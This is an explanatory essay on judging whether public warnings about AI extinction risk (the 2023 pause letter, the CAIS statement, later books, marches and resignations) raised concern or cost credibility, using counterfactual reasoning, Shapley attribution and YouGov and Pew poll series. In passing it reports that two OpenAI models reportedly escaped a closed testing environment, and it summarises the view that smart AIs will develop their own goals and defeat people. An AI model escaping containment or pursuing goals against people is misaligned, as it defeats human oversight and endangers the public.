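# How to tell whether a public warning about AI risk helped or hurt

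## The warnings and the dispute over their effects

Since early 2023, scientists, company employees, writers and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. An *advocacy episode* is one dated public act of this kind: a letter, an op-ed, a book, a resignation or a protest. People who want AI development slowed often credit these episodes with winning over the public and politicians. Others, including some who are just as worried about AI, blame them for making the worry look foolish. It is hard to tell which side is right because opinion about AI was changing anyway, new products kept coming out, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the episode.

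The background to all of it is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and which soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*. The main episodes since then are these:

- 29 March 2023 (dated 22 March): the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
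- 29 March 2023: an op-ed in *TIME* by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023).
- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explains why he left Google, as reported by Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*.
- 30 May 2023: the CAIS statement, one sentence on extinction risk, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
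- 16 September 2025: a book by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 22 October 2025: the superintelligence statement, a call to prohibit AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, publicized in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.
- 28 February 2026: a march past AI company offices in London, with more than 300 people by the count of its co-organizer, PauseAI (2026).
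- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies.
- The week of 10 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic, in a post that drew over 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

The warnings' dates need checking because they determine which polls count as "before". The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had come out the day before. A poll conducted on 25 March therefore measured opinion before most people could have heard of the letter, even though the letter's printed date is earlier. Sources disagree more about the superintelligence statement. Its press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers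 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated 27 March 2026, and the institute's website elsewhere lists the statement under 22 September 2025. The institute's newsletter and a same-day news item, Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), both give 22 October. Signature counts also change over time. The July 2026 letter had 1,134 names on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

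The list also consists mostly of warnings that people noticed. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views by Lichtenberg's account, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Anyone who judges public warnings by the famous cases will probably overestimate the effect of a typical one.

### Claims, hopes and fears

The core claim is that companies are racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, can reliably control, and that the result could be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest version, that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own, come into conflict with people because of them, and win. The CAIS statement claims much less, only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability,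 date or policy. Hinton, in Prakash's report, talked about fake content, lost jobs and misuse as well as control. The requests vary even more than the claims. The pause letter asked companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called for a government moratorium if they would not agree. Yudkowsky wanted everything shut down, and wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The employees of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

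Supporters hope for a *mobilization gain*, an increase in concern, support for action, or action itself that would not have happened without the episode. They expect it to happen in different ways. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff hoped first that the racing companies would stop and coordinate, since a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. They also thought the letter could help channel political will towards regulation. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. A worried employee learns that a thousand colleagues share the worry, and those colleagues learn it too, which can work without persuading any outsiders. Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*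 instead calls for a mass movement on AI, modeled on the campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change. Wilson argues from those campaigns that governments act when large numbers of people demand it. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, thinks such a movement is forming, because each of the group's protests has been bigger than the last. But the crowds would also grow if people were becoming more worried for reasons unrelated to the protests.

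What critics fear is a *credibility loss*: a fall, caused by the episode, in how far an audience trusts the people who warn about AI risk or takes their claims seriously. The pause letter gave them material at once. Two days after it came out, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* carried the concerns of four experts whose own work the letter cited. Some of the signatures were false; the institute explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had maliciously added names. Its staff also found themselves answering the charges that the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Others doubted the motives. A reader commenting on a repost of the *TIME* op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noticed that many people on Hacker News, a forum popular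 with programmers, were suspicious of the pause letter because it looked like the work of the losers in a race. (Elon Musk, its best-known signatory, had co-founded OpenAI and been its largest early donor.)

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, expect most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as "everyone dies" once the first shock has passed. They draw on psychological research finding that people tend to minimize or reject reminders of death to protect their existing view of the world. Such a dismissal would waste the audience's attention but wouldn't necessarily lower anyone's trust in the speaker. Marches raise another concern, shared by some people inside the movement, that bystanders who first encounter the idea of human extinction from AI on a placard may associate it with cranks.

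A single episode can produce both a mobilization gain and a credibility loss, in different audiences or in the same one. A letter might alarm voters and irritate researchers, for example. The facts just listed are reasons to suspect a credibility loss, but they don't measure one, because they show only that four experts were annoyed. Finding out whether the letter lowered trust in the institute among researchers at large in April 2023 would require knowing what they thought of it in March and what they would have thought in April without the letter.

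### Counterfactual, confounder and baseline

Three terms make that problem easier to handle. To illustrate them, suppose a café owner puts a sign on the pavement one Monday. The café sells 240 cups of coffee a day that week, up from 200 the week before.

The 200 cups are the *baseline*, a measurement of the outcome taken before the episode with the same question and method. If the owner had counted customers in the first week and cups in the second, there would be no baseline. Suppose the weather also turned cold on the same Monday, and people buy more coffee in cold weather. The cold is a *confounder*, something else that affects the outcome and coincides with the episode. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the episode, with everything else the same. Here, that is the same cold week with no sign outside.

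The effect of the sign is the gap between the 240 cups and the counterfactual:

effect = what happened − what would have happened without the episode

If the café would have sold 235 cups a day in the cold without the sign, the sign added 5. If it would have sold 250, the sign reduced sales by 10 cups a day, even though sales rose by a fifth that week. The till records the same rise of 40 in both cases, so the owner has to estimate sales without the sign some other way, perhaps from a similar café nearby that had the cold weather and no sign.

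Warnings about AI are harder to judge than the sign in one respect. AI products and incidents prompt people to issue warnings, whereas cold weather did not cause the owner to put up the sign. The pause letter's main demand names GPT-4, and Lichtenberg recounts that the July 2026 letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. Warnings therefore tend to arrive when public concern is likely to rise anyway, so a plain before-and-after comparison will usually overstate their effect.

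### Two verdicts on the same record

The disagreement is sharpest over the effects of the 2023 warnings. On one account, that spring's letters put extinction risk on the political agenda. Wilson concedes that the pause letter did not lead to a pause (Semafor later wrote that Silicon Valley did not heed the call) but argues that it shifted the Overton window, the range of positions considered politically acceptable. On this account, AI risk then reached the global policy agenda, and the UK's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI followed.

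The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organized the statement and, within about a week, cited political reactions to it in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had shared the statement and replied that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, but a federal research plan now called for work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

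Sunak's reply is much stronger evidence than the research plan. He was responding to the statement itself, so his reply would not exist without it, although a social media post takes a prime minister little effort. The White House published the research plan on 23 May 2023, a week before the CAIS statement, so of the two warnings, only the pause letter could have influenced it. The Center's own press release also cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future, a result that the statement released with it could not have caused.

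The opposing account is that capable products drew the attention to AI and the letters changed little. On this view, ChatGPT brought AI to an enormous public, and politicians would have taken an interest without an open letter. The best support for the claim that the letters changed little comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who in November 2025 found "little strong evidence" that the prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. In the polls they cite, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 percent. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the UK summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

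They also have a stake in the answer, since they were arguing for campaigns about jobs and children instead of extinction. Searches are a rough measure of alarm, because many people can be alarmed by a headline without searching for "AI extinction". Even if the letters didn't alarm the public, that does not establish that the products influenced the politicians.

The two sides are partly talking about different people, since Wilson's claim is about governments and the search data are about the public. Several hundred famous signatures could plausibly influence a prime minister's office without increasing search traffic. That outcome would fit a little awkwardly with Wilson's case for a mass movement, which rests on the view that public concern drives governments and not the reverse.

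Their real disagreement is over whether, without the letters of spring 2023 but with ChatGPT and GPT-4 unchanged, Britain would still have held a summit on AI safety that autumn, and whether anyone there would have discussed extinction. The products easily explain why politicians were thinking about AI. They explain less well why politicians were thinking about extinction, since a chatbot that writes essays doesn't bring it to mind. However, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sent threatening messages to some users earlier that year, so the products also caused some alarm. The reader who commented on the repost of Yudkowsky's op-ed thought that the Overton window had already moved noticeably "in the past few weeks". This is useful testimony from the time, but the timing fits either the release of GPT-4 or the pause letter.

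## Stating exactly what is to be attributed

Verdicts on the pause letter differ widely, and all of them could be right. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* concluded that it "Didn't Work", because AI companies carried on regardless. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who signed the letter, told Analytics India Magazine that the Overton window seemed to have shifted, since many countries had begun to debate the harms of AI. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, believed that the letter's authors had undermined their credibility with AI developers, whatever public attention they had won. Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* looks back over about three years of organizing for PauseAI US. At the start, AI safety experts accepted that a pause polled well but said that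 the issue lacked *salience*, meaning that people ranked it low among their concerns, whatever they thought about it. Elmore now sees the idea "zooming through the Overton window".

Gizmodo judged what companies did, Osborne what politicians discussed, Hoffman what developers thought of the authors, and Elmore how an idea fared over years. "Did the letter help?" can't be answered until someone specifies four things: what counts as the episode, what to compare it with, whose reaction matters and how to measure it, and how long to wait. Researchers who skip this step tend to answer whatever question their data fit. *What Is Your Estimand?* asks all quantitative researchers to state their target "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model".

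Here is a version of the question with all four fixed. By the end of October 2023, how much had publishing the pause letter, with its actual text and signatories, changed the share of British members of parliament who thought AI could cause human extinction, compared with the Future of Life Institute publishing nothing that spring? This question has an answer, although probably nobody has the data to find it.

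### One outcome observed, one missing

Statisticians write the subtraction from the café example with *potential outcomes*, the results that would follow from each course of action. For one person, *i*:

effect on *i* = Y*ᵢ*(episode) − Y*ᵢ*(no episode)

Y is whatever the researcher measures, such as a rating of concern about AI from 0 to 10. Suppose a voter would give a 6 in April if the letter came out in March, and a 5 if it didn't. The letter's effect on that voter is +1. If the letter did come out, a pollster who calls in April can record the 6 but not the 5. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

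In daily life people get round the problem by assuming that nothing would have changed if they hadn't acted. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been going on and off by itself. A before-and-after poll makes the same kind of assumption when it uses the March figure to estimate what April's would have been without the letter. That assumption is doubtful here because opinion about AI was also changing for other reasons in the spring of 2023.

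The other way around the problem is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on each individual. A researcher measures some people who saw the warning and others who did not, then subtracts one group's average from the other's. This works well in an experiment, where the researcher decides who reads the letter. But when a letter has made the news worldwide, the people who missed it are mostly people who ignore the news, so researchers need special statistical designs to find a fair comparison group. An outcome like the UK summit can't be averaged at all, because there is only one UK to observe. Resignations from AI companies are a little easier to study because there have been several to compare, though no two people resigned in the same circumstances.

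### Compared with what?

The effect of a cause, Holland stresses, is always relative to another cause. "No letter" could mean that the institute stayed silent, published a milder text, or published the same text later. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 percent of the public would have been worried about AI in June 2023 after silence, 54 percent after the actual letter, and 57 percent after a milder one that asked for safety standards but no pause. The letter would then have raised the share who were worried by 4 points compared with silence and lowered it by 3 points compared with the milder text. A supporter and a critic could agree on all three numbers and still disagree about whether the letter helped, because they were comparing it with different alternatives.

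Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing warnings with different alternatives. When Wilson credits the pause letter with shifting the Overton window, he is implicitly comparing it with no letter. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about jobs and children, so they are comparing a warning about extinction with a different warning.

Comparing a warning with the same text published later only makes sense if the period studied extends past the later date, because until then postponing the warning is the same as not publishing it.

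An evaluation also has to specify what it assumes would have happened if the institute had published nothing. Someone else might have issued a warning instead, and the Center for AI Safety did release its own statement two months later. An organization deciding whether to publish should account for such replacements, because they would really happen. A historian who wants to know whether public warnings mattered at all should instead imagine that nobody issued any.

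### What belongs to the episode

Most public warnings combine several things that could each have an effect. The pause letter's text, for example, reached the public together with its famous signatories' names and a wave of press coverage. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* describes the same problem in medicine. "Starting breastfeeding" covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner, and babies who get only breast milk as well as babies who get supplements, so the effect of one version may not hold for another. Similarly, a letter with identical wording but without Elon Musk's signature would be a different version of the pause letter. Polls taken after 29 March can at best measure the effect of the whole package. That is enough to answer "what did this letter do?", but it is a poor guide for an organizer who wants to reuse the text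 with other signatories.

Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* appeared on the same day as the letter, so comparing polls from before and after that day can't separate their effects. An analyst can treat the two as one episode or look for evidence other than timing, such as which of them a politician quoted.

The organizers choose the letter's text and names, but not its coverage. Coverage is largely a consequence of the letter, so it is part of the letter's effect, as is the Reuters story about experts who disowned it. An analyst who compares only people who saw equal amounts of coverage excludes one of the main ways a letter can work.

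We can be too strict about how exactly a cause must be stated. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that epidemiologists have long and successfully studied states such as obesity and high cholesterol as causes. It objects that they could no longer do so if they accepted the view that nobody can meaningfully say how many deaths obesity causes. The reasoning behind that view is that exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even if they remove the same weight. A letter is an easier case than obesity because it is an act with a date. "Alarm about AI" is more like obesity because people can spread it in many ways with different consequences. A claim that alarm has helped or hurt is therefore much vaguer than a claim about one letter, though not necessarily meaningless.

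### Causes that need each other

The two accounts of 2023, on which either the letters or the products put AI risk on the agenda, treat the letters and products as rivals. They may have needed each other, since a chatbot alone seldom brings extinction to mind and an open letter about a technology that nobody has used is easy to ignore. The table gives invented figures for the rise in public concern, in points:

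| | No product release | Product release |
|---|---|---|
| **No letter** | 0 | 3 |
| **Letter** | 1 | 8 |

The letter's effect is 1 point if there is no release and 5 points (8 − 3) if there is one, so anyone who asks for "the" effect of the letter has to say which case they mean. The release adds 3 points without the letter and 7 with it. If both happened, the letter made a difference of 5 points and the release a difference of 7. These add up to 12, more than the total rise of 8, because both calculations include the four points (8 − 1 − 3) that exist only because both events happened.

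The total can also come out too low. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Without one of them, the world would still have got calculus from the other, so each made a difference of zero.

Sempere prefers the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It takes each possible order of arrival, notes what each cause adds when its turn comes, and averages:

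- Letter first: the letter adds 1, then the release adds 7.
- Release first: the release adds 3, then the letter adds 5.
- Average: the letter gets (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, and the release gets (7 + 3) / 2 = 5.

The shares now sum to 8. The orders are imaginary, so it doesn't matter that GPT-4 came out before the pause letter. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed that only this rule distributes the whole total, treats interchangeable contributors alike, gives nothing to a contributor who never changes anything, and stays consistent when separate results are added together.

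Splitting the 4 joint points equally is only one option. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that a reasonable rule must credit each cause with the effect it would have had alone, but may divide the joint effect in any proportion. On the figures above, the letter could be credited with anything from 1 to 5 points and the release with anything from 3 to 7. Weitze recommends reporting the whole range, because otherwise a campaigner could credit the letter with 5 points and a skeptic with 1, without either explaining why.

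His conditions do rule out some common ways of assigning credit. One is "last-touch" attribution, which advertisers often use to credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer saw. Here it would give the letter all 8 points because the letter came second. People do much the same when they credit a new policy to whichever warning came just before it.

The ranges also assume that the letter could have appeared without the release. That is doubtful for the pause letter, because its demand referred to GPT-4. If the letter could not have appeared without the release, even its 1 point depended on the release, and Weitze's formula gives wider ranges of 0 to 5 for the letter and 3 to 8 for the release.

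### The difference made and the share of credit

Someone deciding whether to publish a letter needs to know its *marginal effect*, the difference it would make given everything else that is happening. If the product is already out, that effect is 5 points. If the organizers must decide before they know whether the product will be released, and they think a release has probability *p*, they should expect an effect of 1 + 4*p* points, which is 2 points when *p* is one in four. The Shapley share of 3 points would be the right forecast only if *p* were one half.

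*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) uses two rescues to show that people can make bad decisions when they count only their share of the lives saved. In the first, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people will raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each person's share is twenty lives. That is more than ten, so the fifth joins, and ten people die who could have been saved. In the second rescue, only four people are available, all four are needed, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. That person's share of the miners' rescue is twenty-five lives, which is less than fifty, so they leave and the hundred die. Comparing the total number of lives saved gives the right answer both times. An organization deciding whether to sign a joint letter is in the first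 situation if the letter already has enough names, and in the second if it will fail without one more.

Sempere disagrees and advises people to maximize their Shapley shares. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project, which needs all $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or two separate projects, which produce 10 units each. If both back the joint project, each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 15, and neither can do better by switching alone. Yet the separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. Each person's Shapley share is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so maximizing shares leads them to the better plan.

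This is a trap, but Parfit offers a way to avoid it without relying on shares. He says people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting differently, and whether they could persuade it to. This advice seems better because it helps Alice and Bob without sending a fifth rescuer to the miners. So two groups that each plan a letter for the same month should compare possible joint plans as well as their own next steps.

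Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but together they killed him. Similarly, the pause letter and the CAIS statement may each have been enough to get extinction discussed at the UK summit. If so, neither had a marginal effect on that outcome, though together they caused it. A historian who assessed them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the warnings of 2023 did nothing.

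A funder who supports several organizations can use shares to add up their results without counting the same 4 points twice, and Weitze thinks attribution is mainly useful for this kind of communication. Paying people by their shares is riskier. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, proved that Shapley's rule, along with a wider family of fair-looking rules, can reward a person most for the choice that is worst for everyone. In their proof, a person can produce either something of tiny value alone or something much more valuable for which somebody else gets all the credit, so the first choice earns them more. A campaign group paid this way would rather hold a small protest of its own than help with a far more effective letter credited entirely to another group.

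### Effects that run through later episodes

One warning can lead to another. Suppose a letter in March raises concern by 2 points directly and also inspires a statement in May that raises it by 3 more. The letter's effect by July is 5 points. An analyst who holds the May statement fixed finds only 2, and one who credits the letter with 5 and the statement with 3 counts 3 points twice. At the end of April, the letter's effect is 2 points by any method, because the statement has not yet appeared.

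A warning can also do harm that appears only later. Researchers who felt embarrassed at having signed one letter might refuse to sign a better one a year later, and no poll in the weeks after the first letter could detect that. Measuring over a longer period can capture such effects, but it also makes them harder to separate from the effects of product releases, scandals and elections. Three years after the pause letter, it would be very hard to say how much of the movement that Elmore describes resulted from the letter.

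### Gains and losses by audience

Because one letter can win over one audience and put off another, a single score would hide part of its effect. The safer rule is to record every audience and outcome on its own line, and to combine them only afterwards. With invented figures:

| Audience and outcome | Without the letter | With the letter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who support a pause | 50% | 56% | +6 |
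| Officials who trust the organizers' advice | 40% | 30% | −10 |

Averaging the two effects gives −2, but that number isn't meaningful because the groups differ in size and power and the questions differ too. Weighting every person equally would make the officials' effect negligible because there are so few of them. Whether the letter helped overall depends on how much each effect matters for the goal, and that can change. The officials' trust may matter more while they are drafting a bill, and the voters' support more before an election. Two people can therefore agree on every effect but disagree about whether the letter helped overall, and it helps to know when they disagree only about how much each effect matters.

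Opposite effects can also cancel out within one audience. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with no average effect may still leave a sizable group worse off. Even a perfect experiment cannot reveal exactly how large that group is. Suppose 60 percent of AI researchers would trust an organization without its letter and 60 percent would trust it with the letter. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 40 percent of them lost their trust and a different 40 percent gained it. Both possibilities fit the data, because nobody can observe the same researcher with and without the letter.

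Background information narrows the possible range for the share of researchers who lost trust. If half the researchers work in companies, and trust fell among them from 60 to 40 percent while it rose among the academics from 60 to 80 percent, then at least 10 percent of all researchers lost trust. The range is then 10–40 percent instead of 0–40 percent.

A warning can both help and hurt its cause with the same reader. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives the example of a cancer treatment that improves survival by fighting the disease but harms patients through its side effects. Similarly, the argument in a warning letter might make a reader more worried about AI, while the list of signatories makes that reader trust the organizers less. A pollster who asks only "Do you agree with the letter?" mixes the two reactions. Asking separately about the danger and about the people warning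 of it would distinguish them, and would let the organizers see whether to change the argument or the signatories next time.

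## Reading movements in opinion polls

Most people look first to opinion polls for evidence that a warning mobilized the public. A baseline requires asking the same question in the same way more than once, but few pollsters have done this with questions about AI. Our World in Data points out that most surveys on the subject cover a single point in time.

The longest series about human extinction comes from the polling company YouGov. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The company has asked again several times since:

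| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

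The series begins five days after the pause letter, when 46 percent of Americans were concerned, so it has no baseline from before the letter. Concern could have risen from, say, 40 percent in mid-March 2023 or fallen from 50 percent, and either change would reflect the combined effect of the letter, GPT-4 and everything else that happened in those weeks. This problem is common, because pollsters often start asking about an issue only once it is in the news.

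YouGov also mentioned the letter just before asking about extinction, and quoted its phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran the second poll a few days later, after feedback on social media and in the press. It moved the pause question after the extinction question, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and skipped the question about concern for anyone who thought that AI couldn't possibly end humanity. The result was again 46 percent. Mentioning the letter therefore probably did not inflate the first figure by much, though YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have offset each other.

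### Substitutes for the missing baseline

Other pollsters asked Americans about AI before the letter. A Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022 found 82 percent in favor of government regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) asked 2,444 adults almost the same question on 14 April, two weeks after the letter, and estimated that 70 percent were in favor.

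Those 15 points probably reflect differences between the polls rather than the effect of the warnings. Both polls also asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and the share who expected more good was 9 percent in Monmouth's poll and 48 percent in Elsey and Moss's. If both changes were real, Americans became much keener on regulating AI and much more optimistic about it within three months. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have suggested something hostile, and Elsey and Moss offered a wider choice of answers. Anyone who treats the polls as one series also has to explain why support for regulation fell from 82 to 55 percent during the two months when ChatGPT became famous.

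Pew Research Center has asked since 2021, before the letter, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. According to its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37 percent said so in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Chatbots reached a mass audience and the warnings came out between the 2022 and 2023 readings, so either could explain the one big jump.

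Pew's question is also a poor substitute for YouGov's. The two can't be measuring the same worry, because they rank young and old in opposite orders. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of people aged 65 or over. In Pew's figures for the same year, 61 percent of the older group were worried, compared with 42 percent of the younger group.

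A poll's total can stay nearly flat while opinion shifts within age groups. In Pew's polls, the overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023. But among adults under 30, it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, and among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent.

### How large a difference has to be

A pollster who interviews 1,100 people, and then another 1,100 the next day, will get slightly different results even though nobody has changed their mind. The usual measure of this chance variation is the *standard error*. If a share *p* of the public is concerned and the pollster interviews *n* people at random, it is

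standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 45 percent and 1,100 people, this comes to 1.5 points. The difference between two such polls contains the chance error of both, so its standard error is larger, at 2.1 points. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in twenty. So two polls of 1,100 people near 45 percent must differ by

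1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,100) ≈ 4.2 points

Real polls need a larger difference than this. YouGov selects respondents from a panel of volunteers and then gives more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented, such as a particular age or education level. Unequal weights make the result noisier. A standard approximation multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. YouGov (2026) gives *s* as 0.809 for its spring 2026 poll, which makes the variance 1.65 times as large and the standard error 1.29 times as large. The two polls must then differ by about 5.3 points. (The same approximation reproduces YouGov's published margin of error for that poll, 3.8 points.)

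Suppose that a warning really does raise concern by 3 points, from 45 to 48 percent. The chance that a pair of polls will detect a real change of a given size is called their *power*. Two polls of 1,100 with YouGov's weighting have a power of only about 20 percent here, so four times out of five the analyst would report no significant change. The usual target is 80 percent, which requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300 people per poll

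before weighting, and about 7,200 after it. Only the first reading in YouGov's series is that large. A finding of "no significant change" from ordinary polls is therefore weak evidence that a warning did nothing. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. If two small polls do happen to detect the 3-point rise, they must overestimate it, because they can only detect it by showing a difference of at least 5.3 points.

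Interviewing the same people twice measures change more precisely for the same money. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 Americans who answered in both the spring and the summer of 2026. When the center compared its two full samples, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 2.4 points, give or take 4.8. When it compared each person's two answers, the share fell by 1.4 points, give or take 3.7. Interviewing about two-thirds more people would have improved precision by the same amount. One drawback is that answering questions about AI may make people pay more attention to it afterwards.

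### What changed between 2023 and 2026

If YouGov's other polls had weights about as uneven as those of spring 2026, two changes in the series are too large to attribute to chance. Concern fell from 43 percent in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 36 percent a year later, a drop larger than the 4.6-point threshold. After what YouGov called little change in March 2025, it rose from 37 to 43 percent by June, when the threshold was 5.2 points. YouGov (2025) reported this as an increase, which is probably right, though rounding makes the margin thin. The 3-point fall during 2023 is about at the threshold, and the 2-point rise from June 2025 to spring 2026 is well below it.

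Neither of the two clear changes in concern matches a famous warning. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI while concern was falling, and none of the best-known letters, books or marches came out between March and June 2025. The well-known book and the superintelligence statement both appeared in autumn 2025, between polls that showed a statistically insignificant rise of 2 points. These polls have too little statistical power to rule out an effect of 3 or 4 points from either. The fall in concern may not mean that people changed their minds, because YouGov ran the two polls differently. In November 2023 it put the question to adults on a single day, whereas a year later it interviewed only citizens, over several days, as part of a long survey about AI. In spring 2026 the extinction question came thirtieth, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and conscious machines.

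Whether concern appears to have risen or fallen depends on the starting point. Concern in spring 2026 was 9 points higher than in late 2024 but a point lower than in April 2023, so a campaigner and a skeptic can each truthfully cite the change that suits them. YouGov noted that the late 2024 figure was lower than that of April 2023. Seven readings can be paired in 21 ways, and on average about one of those pairs would pass the significance test by chance even if opinion had never changed. Analysts can avoid these problems by choosing which readings to compare before they see the results.

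Because the figures at the start and end are similar, if three years of warnings added a lot of lasting concern, something else must have removed about as much. That is possible, for example because people got used to chatbots, but anyone who claims it happened has to identify what removed the concern.

### How wording changes the level

In October 2025, 53 percent of the 1,770 adults interviewed by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, thought human extinction from AI likely. The difference almost certainly comes from the questions and the samples, because YouGov's own series barely changed over about the same period. Plotting both figures on one chart would make it look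 as if the fear had halved in seven months.

Time limits have a large effect too. In April 2023, 44 percent of YouGov's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity at some point. Elsey and Moss asked about fixed periods that same month and estimated that 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22 percent within fifty. When a poll asks for a number, the answers can be summarized in several ways, and a journalist could report any of them as the view of the typical American. Rethink Priorities (2023), the think tank where Elsey and Moss work, asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent and the most common was about 1 percent.

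Elsey and Moss point out that respondents could take YouGov's "how concerned" to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Somebody who gives extinction a 1 percent chance could reasonably answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible. Other answers in the April 2023 poll suggest that many people do respond to how bad extinction would be. Before YouGov named any causes, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. After it named some, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Those answers make no sense as judgments of probability, since nuclear weapons are only one of the possible causes.

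People also agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, Android Central (2025) reported, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would improve but never surpass human intelligence. Since 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least 14 percent must have thought both likely. The two beliefs can both be true, because a machine less intelligent than people could still be dangerous, but few of those people can have thought them through.

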